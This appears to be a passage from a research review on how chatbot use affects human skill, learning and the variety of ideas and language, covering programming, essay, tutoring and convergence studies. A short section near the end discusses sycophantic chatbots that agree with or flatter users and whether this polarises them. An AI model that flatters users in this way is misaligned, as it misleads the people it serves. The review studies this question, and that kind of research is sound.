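Shen and Tamkin's experiment mostly avoids that problem, because their assistant could write fully correct code for both tasks. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

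The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper calls this 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%.) They weren't significantly faster on average, though all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is worrying because people need that skill to check a chatbot's code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the group without the assistant running into more errors and having to fix them alone.

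Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| What the participant did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
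| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, close to the average for people without AI. So an assistant may do little harm to learning if people use it to understand what they are doing. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups, of two to seven people each, are also too small to rank.

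Participants in the experiment had little reason to learn. They received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could, and they took the quiz straight afterwards. A programmer who expected to use Trio for years might have asked more questions. But many real jobs also put people under pressure to work fast, and the gap appeared among experienced programmers as well as newer ones.

The trial runs for Shen and Tamkin's study provide evidence that people hand over work to AI even when told not to. In one, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to get a comparison group that didn't use AI.

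### Essays and brain activity

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used scalp sensors (electroencephalography, or EEG) to measure electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. They still seemed less engaged when they later wrote without ChatGPT. The paper calls this "cognitive debt".

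The study doesn't show that ChatGPT damages the brain, although newspapers took it as evidence of that. Anyone who hands over work will show less of the brain activity that goes with it, just as someone taking a lift uses their legs less than someone on the stairs. Failing to recall an essay may only mean that the person didn't write much of it. The relevant result for skill loss comes from the last session, when people wrote unaided, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part in it. Even if they were split equally, comparing two groups of nine would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

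*Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) also criticised the study's small sample, its EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of the detail needed to reproduce them. The study gives reasonable grounds for a larger one that grades unaided essays before and after several months of chatbot use, but on its own it adds little to the case for lasting skill loss. The term "cognitive debt" is now also used for other things, including a software team's fading understanding of its own program, so two papers about cognitive debt may not concern the same problem.

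### Four tutoring trials

If chatbots generally prevented learning, students with an AI tutor would do worse than students without one. Trials reported in 2026 mostly found otherwise.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers built about half their mathematics lessons around the Gemini chatbot for eight weeks. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students there who were behind in mathematics practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested an optional study assistant at the University of Maryland. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI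 tools for their own classes, then chose at random which classes would get them first.

| Trial | Size | Comparison group | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 students | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 schools | Other remedial teaching, often with software but no AI tutor | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test |
| Jing Liu and colleagues | 2,379 students | The same or similar courses without the assistant | −0.37 in final grades in sections of the same course, −0.29 across all courses |
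| Jun Li and colleagues | 7,200 students | Classes that got their AI tools a term later | +0.26 to +0.32, mostly on supervised exams |

The positive results may differ less than they seem. Allowing for the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 in Sierra Leone, and from 0.02 to 0.51 for whole classes in the 19 universities. The Tennessee estimate falls within both ranges, so chance alone could explain why one gain looks four times as large as another.

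The result from the 19 universities has another weakness. In the AI classes, instructors removed the scores of students who didn't agree to share their data, on average about a fifth of the class. If those students scored half a standard deviation below their classmates, leaving them out would raise the AI classes' average by about 0.1 standard deviations. That could explain part, but probably not all, of the gain in the analysis of individual students.

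### Why the results might differ

The results differ partly because the comparison groups had different resources. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a chatbot may have added more there than in Tennessee, where many students in the comparison group also had mathematics software. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains in Tennessee were about what Khan Academy practice would produce without any AI.

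The Tennessee students also hardly used the tutor. Almost all tried it, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In Sierra Leone, the teacher set the goals, put students in pairs with Gemini and led a discussion afterwards, so using it was part of the lesson. Direct answers made up 2.1% of Gemini's messages, and most of the rest were questions that guided students towards a solution.

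Guidance seems to matter in universities too. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) found that encouraging economics students to use an AI assistant did not change their grades, while guidance on how to use it improved their final exam scores. The instructors in Jun Li's trial often designed tools that made students attempt a problem before getting help. But Fischer and colleagues found that students did better when they could ask the tutor whatever they liked from the start, so withholding answers can't be the whole explanation.

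Maryland's assistant was closer to an ordinary chatbot. About 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Bartanen (2026) notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer. Unguarded answers may have harmed the students, as they had in Turkey, but these figures don't establish that.

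But Bartanen also notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that about 40% of those used it only once. If using it had caused the whole fall in grades, each user's grades would have dropped by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class. An effect that large is not believable for a tool that many of them opened once.

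Something else must explain most of the fall in grades. Having an official assistant may have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework, which would still be a harm from chatbots, though not from this one. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few stricter markers could also have made a large difference by chance. Students in the assistant's classes took much less part in online quizzes and discussions, which may have lowered their grades directly and makes final grades a poor measure of unaided ability. The Maryland trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors cause skill loss, and the university is right to want more evidence before offering the assistant to everyone. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that it has not yet done so.

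The average gains also hide differences between students. In Sierra Leone, students who started with stronger mathematics benefited more. Google estimated that a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one the same distance below gained about 0.06. The estimated losses in Maryland were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university. If chatbots help people who already have a skill more than people who are still acquiring it, students could gain on average even while those who most need to learn fail to.

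### Years of use

None of these experiments tested people after years of regular chatbot use. The Tennessee trial lasted two years, but its students seldom talked to the tutor. Jun Li and colleagues observed few classes in a second or third term, so they can't say whether the gains last. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, those with AI help gave more accurate answers during practice but scored only marginally higher on a test just a week later.

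There is even less evidence about people like Anna, who had a skill before they had a chatbot. The experiments in schools, universities and programming all tested whether people learned something new. Shen and Tamkin cite research on consultants for whom AI worked like an "exoskeleton", letting them do technical work that they couldn't do once it was removed. The consultants hadn't lost a skill, because they had never gained a lasting one. A translator with twenty years' experience might keep her skill through years of disuse, as people do with riding a bicycle, or lose it gradually, as they do with a language they no longer speak.

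The harm could also shrink with longer use, as people adapt. A student who gets a bad exam mark after a term of pasting in chatbot answers may change how he studies, and teachers are already moving tests back into supervised rooms. A ten-week experiment is too short to show much of this adaptation.

### What would refute the claim

The simplest way to refute the claim that chatbots prevent learning would be to show that long-term users perform as well unaided as people who haven't used them. Researchers can't ask people to avoid chatbots for years, and many people would cheat if asked. But an accounting firm could randomly assign each new recruit one kind of work to do with a chatbot and another to do without. One recruit might use it for tax but not payroll, and another the reverse. After two years, all the recruits would take a supervised test on both, without chatbots. If they did as well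 on the work they had done with a chatbot as on the work they had done alone, that would be strong evidence against the claim, at least for accounting.

Comparing each person with themselves also reduces the number of recruits needed. If scores on the two kinds of work correlated at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 800 recruits, compared with over 3,000 if each recruit belonged to only one group. The main risk is that a recruit who got used to quick answers on tax might put less effort into payroll as well, and the comparison would not show that loss.

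To test for a decline in existing skill, the firm could run the same study with experienced accountants and test them at the start as well. If their scores held steady in both kinds of work, they would not be losing skills through disuse.

An exam wouldn't show whether people still check a chatbot's work, because someone like Clara would do well in it. Researchers could instead plant a few harmless errors in the chatbot's drafts every month and count how many users catch. If long-term users caught as many as new ones, the test would show no sign of reduced checking. If they caught fewer, the researchers could offer a bonus for every error found. Users who then caught as many as anyone else would have kept the skill but stopped using it. Those who still missed the errors would have lost the skill or never learned it.

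## Convergence of ideas and language across users

Convergence is a decline in the variety of ideas or wording among people who use the same or similar chatbots. It can harm a population even if every member benefits, unlike the loss of a skill, which harms the individual.

Suppose six villages each plan a fundraising event. On their own, they choose a quiz, a dog show, a plant sale, a concert, a fun run and a raft race, which visitors would rate 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10. With a chatbot's help, the first four villages all hold a quiz rated 7, and the other two hold a fun run rated 8. Every village has a better event, and the average rating rises from 5.5 to 7.3. But there are now two kinds of event instead of six, and a family that would have gone to all six may skip the third quiz.

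The chatbot gave every village the same good advice, so the loss from convergence did not come from hallucination or bias. This kind of convergence also differs from the spread of a true belief. If all six villages learn from the chatbot that their date clashes with the county show and move their events, their plans become more alike, but nothing valuable is lost. Agreement is a loss only if there are several good answers, or if people stop looking before they find the right one.

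### The argument

The case that chatbots do harm in this way has five premises:

1. Different chatbots give similar answers.
2. Users adopt those answers.
3. As a result, variety across users falls.
4. The lost variety matters.
5. Later models learn from what users write, which narrows the range further.

The first premise matters because people could otherwise restore variety by using different companies' chatbots. Harm can occur without the fifth, but it might level off.

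### Do different chatbots give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times per model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the answers were, with 1 as a perfect match. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

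Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity score was already 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, which still indicates some convergence, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

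Neither team had human answers for comparison, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, 80.5% involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. The team tried to collect human answers online but abandoned them as a baseline because it suspected that most came from chatbots.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids disputes about similarity scores by asking for single words. It asked 105 models 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When told simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, though it is not a common word in English. Parikh had records of what people name in 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them.

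This is good evidence for the first premise, at least for short answers without context. Real users usually supply some context, which might make the answers more varied. For example, a user who mentions their village's river might get a suggestion for a raft race.

### Where the similarity comes from

An early experiment suggested that post-training causes the similarity, in which case companies could perhaps train it away. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared essays that people wrote alone, with a base model, or with a model trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained model made different people's essays more alike. Most of the effect came from text the model contributed, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

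More recent work suggests that post-training mostly brings out preferences the base model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers were already very similar once models had learned to imitate example replies, and that preference training added little. They then trained a base model on general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they later tested. The model still favoured one comparison for each of four topics, such as a river for time.

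Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not stop the model from writing about rivers. The model could eventually learn an unlikely metaphor from five to seven copies of it. Companies can therefore change a particular answer, but they would struggle to do this for every possible question.

### What happens to people's work

In the best-known early experiment on users, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some people wrote short stories with ideas from a language model and others wrote without them. The 600 readers who evaluated the 293 stories found those with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, but those stories were more like one another. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, estimated that AI help lowers the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations.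 That would be a large effect, but the meta-analysis had limited data on diversity.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) gives a clearer picture of when variety falls. In the experiment, 644 people wrote and explained metaphors for experiences such as a boring class. Some worked alone. Others saw five suggestions from GPT-4o before they wrote. A third group thought of their own metaphors and received suggestions only for the explanations. The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the rest of its group, so higher numbers mean less variety.

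| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI suggested explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other first languages | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Variety fell when the chatbot supplied the ideas but hardly changed when people supplied their own. Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but that difference was no longer detectable when GPT-4o suggested the metaphors.

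The participants still kept much of their variety. Dong and Yakura also had models write metaphors as simulated participants, using details such as each person's age and first language. These metaphors were far more alike than those of any human group. GPT-4o's suggestions closed only about 15% to 30% of the gap in similarity between unaided people and the simulated participants, depending on the model used for the simulation.

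This experiment does not show that chatbots can safely polish people's writing. GPT-4o could not alter the third group's metaphors, so the metaphors were bound to stay fairly varied. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, that group's work was also more uniform than the work of people without AI.

Chatbots that are free to edit a whole text seem to change its content as well as its style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, using a human expert's feedback. The students' own revisions had been small and varied in direction, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped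 "perhaps" and added a condition under which the country would be ready.

The same paper reports a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive chatbot use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a strong opinion may have let it write more. The editing experiment is therefore better evidence that chatbots push different writers in the same direction.

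### Chatbots' favourite words in speech and news

Words that chatbots favour have spread into conversation, where people can't simply paste a chatbot's answer. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), since extended to April 2026, analysed unscripted speech from 824,634 podcast episodes. It compared each word ChatGPT favoured with a mixture of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

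An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots cause such changes. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of other tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Human conversation partners influence each other in a similar way, but a chatbot can talk with hundreds of millions of people.

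News writing shows a similar pattern in many languages, though journalists may be pasting in some of the text from chatbots. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. Words that chatbots favour became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The average rise was 15.1%, while comparable words fell by 4.5%.

These changes don't prove that language has become less varied. If people who always said "explore" now sometimes say "delve", their vocabulary has grown. The changes can also reverse. By the end of the podcast study, "delve" had fallen 15% below its expected level in science and technology and 35% below it in a general sample. Newer models use the word less, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase"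 stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people associate them with chatbots.

### When lost variety matters

Losing variety does the most damage when a group needs one excellent idea rather than many decent ones. Suppose 20 engineers look for a way to stop a leak, and their ideas have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If they come up with 15 different ideas, the best will have an expected quality of about 67. If a chatbot raises the average to 55 but leaves them with only four different ideas, the best will have an expected quality of about 65. The group's best idea is likely to be worse even though each engineer's idea is better on average. The chatbot would have to raise the average by more than 7 points to make up for the lost variety.

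In Dong and Yakura's experiment, AI suggestions helped the weakest metaphors more than the strongest. The suggestions raised novelty and surprise ratings for the least original writers in both language groups, but the most original writers with other first languages showed no detectable gain. A company looking for one brilliant slogan may therefore gain little from giving all its staff the same chatbot.

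In other cases, variety has little value. Patients don't benefit from doses being written in different ways, and shared conventions make scientific papers easier to read. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes the problem as one of incentives. An author who adopts the common style gets clearer prose, while much of the harm from lost distinctiveness falls on other people. Authors may therefore conform more than is good for everyone, even if some conformity is useful. Doshi and Hauser make a similar point about stories. Writers who learn that readers prefer their AI-assisted work have a reason to use AI more, which could further reduce the variety of stories (University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*).

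### The lock-in hypothesis

The last premise is that convergence reinforces itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea most fully. Lock-in is a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while alternatives disappear. The hypothesis is that chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from people who now hold them more confidently.

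The mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each round has four steps:

1. Every user takes a new, imperfect measurement and averages it with their own earlier ones.
2. The chatbot learns what each user currently believes and combines these beliefs. It multiplies each user's stated confidence by a trust factor, λ₁.
3. The chatbot tells everyone the result.
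4. Each user combines this with their own measurements, multiplying the chatbot's stated confidence by a second trust factor, λ₂.

The users mistakenly treat the chatbot as an independent source. Its answer already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again each time they hear it.

Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much confidence survives a round trip. One unit of confidence in the chatbot's belief becomes λ₂ units for each user. When all the users report back, the chatbot receives

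(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ units.

If this number is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate. The echo eventually outweighs the measurements, and the group has zero probability of settling on the truth. If the number is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach the truth. With 100 users and both trust factors at 0.1, the number is exactly 1. If both factors rise to 0.11, the number becomes 1.21 and the group fails to reach the truth.

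Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, and with a billion users it seems almost impossible to avoid. But they note that trust in each person usually falls as a group grows. If the chatbot gave each of its N − 1 users a weight of 1/(N − 1), averaging their confidence instead of adding it up, the number would be λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if users gave the chatbot's claims more weight than its stated confidence implied. Some people may do that, but it's a much stronger assumption.

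The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. The locked-in belief is roughly an average of everyone's early measurements, so it could be extremely close to the truth if many people make independent errors. The danger is greater if people start with the same misconception, because later evidence can't correct it.

### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also tested the idea with opinions instead of numbers. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people with different views on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for young people, and an authority that read and summarised everyone's views. After up to 200 rounds of consulting the authority, the simulated people had moved close to one end of the range of opinion on all four topics tested.

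The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, but it used one model for every person, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's tendencies. The simulated people also received no new outside evidence, whereas real people get it from the news and from disagreements with relatives.

The real usage data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 740,000 conversations after removing repetitive ones. They extracted concepts from the messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart users' concepts were. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

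The study tested two predictions. The first was that the variety of concepts in users' messages would fall over time. On the main measure, it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The second was that the trend would turn downwards whenever a new version replaced an old one, because the new version had learned from more recent human data. It did so at all three replacements, though some other measures of variety gave mixed results. An analysis of the most active 1% of users estimated a decline on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

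A change in the trend each time a new version replaces an old one suggests that the new version affects what users write, because most other influences on users would change gradually. But a new version could narrow the range of what people write even if it had learned nothing from earlier users, for instance by being better at coding and attracting more programmers. What users ask a chatbot about may also differ from what they believe. The data fit the hypothesis but don't establish that a feedback loop exists, and Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

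Another model suggests that retraining need not reduce variety at all. In one version of Thejaswi's model, each author's style settles at a mixture of the style they prefer and the chatbot's style. If everyone gives the chatbot's style a weight c, the difference between two authors is

(1 − c) × (difference between their preferred styles).

With c at 0.4, authors end up 60% as different from one another as they would like to be. If companies retrain the chatbot on the authors' writing, the shared style changes but the authors get no closer together, because the chatbot's style cancels out when we compare them.

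The two models disagree because authors in Thejaswi's model have preferences that the chatbot can't change, while in the lock-in model the echo can overwhelm what users find out for themselves. Whether the fifth premise is true therefore depends on how much of people's taste and knowledge the chatbot can't influence. It may well influence taste less than beliefs about distant events, which few people can check.

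### Older media and the right comparison

Newspapers, television and search engines standardised ideas and language long before chatbots. A person without a chatbot might copy the first recipe on Google, and people who watched the same three television channels probably shared many of the same jokes. The experiments mostly don't account for this. Dong and Yakura, for example, ended the session of anyone who repeatedly switched to another browser tab, so the participants without AI had less access to outside sources than most writers do. Chatbots may reduce variety less in ordinary life than in these experiments, because they partly replace other shared sources.

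Chatbots could still make ideas and language converge more than what they replace. Parikh cites a study in which all 27 models tested offered less diverse information than a web search. Someone who searches for wedding speeches sees several and has to choose, while a chatbot typically supplies one. A chatbot can also influence how people phrase a private message, which television seldom did directly.

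### Can prompting or personalisation restore variety?

Simple changes to a request make the answers somewhat more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and the answers varied more on their measures of meaning. With the most effective wordings, the share of answers expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of those they could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

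Asking for originality can also lead many users to the same second choice. When models in Parikh's census didn't name ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers were mustard. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that an AI agent that repeatedly made ideas bolder greatly reduced their diversity, because many of them came to involve scents. Ideas were more diverse when people guided how the AI explored the problem, and most diverse when people worked without AI.

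In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became less varied when the model led the work or offered suggestions. Companies could design chatbots to ask for users' own ideas first, as in Dong and Yakura's third group. Much depends on the default settings, because users have little reason to insist on this themselves when they get the higher ratings and everyone shares the loss of variety.

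Personalised chatbots might preserve variety by learning each user's style. In Thejaswi's model, they can keep authors permanently different from one another. But *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalisation without limits could trap people in filter bubbles, where they meet only views they already hold. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

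### How people can converge and polarise at once

Users can converge in some ways even if sycophancy drives them apart in others, because variety has more than one dimension. If a chatbot agrees with everyone, people who disagree should move further apart, as in the Bayesian model where some users become certain of the truth and others of the falsehood. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) distinguishes how many kinds of idea a group has, how evenly people are spread across them, and how far apart they are.

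A group's views can become less varied and more polarised at the same time. Suppose ten people hold ten different views on a tax, one at each point on a scale from 1 (opposition) to 10 (support). After a year of chatbot use, five are at 2 and five are at 9. The number of different views has fallen from ten to two, but the standard deviation has risen from 2.9 to 3.5. The people on each side may also use the same arguments in the same phrases, since they got them from similar chatbots.

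What a user says probably affects whether a chatbot tends more to give its usual answer or to agree with them. Someone who asks for a bakery name has expressed no opinion to agree with, so they get the usual answer, while someone who says that a tax is theft gives the chatbot a view to support. In a simulation of group opinion, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that giving a model a profile of the user made no meaningful difference unless the model was also instructed to be agreeable or disagreeable. A neutral model made opinions more moderate, especially in groups whose members already thought alike.

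The best current evidence from studies of people favours convergence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, and a more sycophantic chatbot had a smaller effect. These results fit the simulation fairly well. Today's chatbots don't seem to push users apart on average, though a future chatbot that knew its users better and flattered them more might.

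### What would refute the claim

The first premise would be false if people's answers to the same requests were as concentrated as chatbots'. Parikh's comparison makes this unlikely for single words, but nobody has ruled it out for speeches, business plans or advice. Researchers could test this by collecting handwritten answers from people in supervised rooms, which would avoid the problem that Schaeffer's team had online.

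To test the effect on users, researchers could randomly assign school classes to do a year's projects with a chatbot or with only books and a search engine, and then count the different topics and arguments in each class's finished work. Because variety is measured across a whole class, each class would count as one observation, however many pupils it had. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 classes in each arm. If the classes with chatbots produced equally varied work, that would be strong evidence against convergence in schools. If their work was less varied but their best projects were better, the loss of variety might not be harmful.

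Testing for lock-in requires an AI company's help. The company could train two versions of its next model, one of them without any of people's writing or ratings since 2022, and assign each version to a random set of regions for several years. Researchers would regularly survey people's beliefs in both sets of regions, without a chatbot present. If the variety of beliefs fell equally in both, chatbots might still be making people more alike, but training on their own users' writing and ratings would not be the reason.
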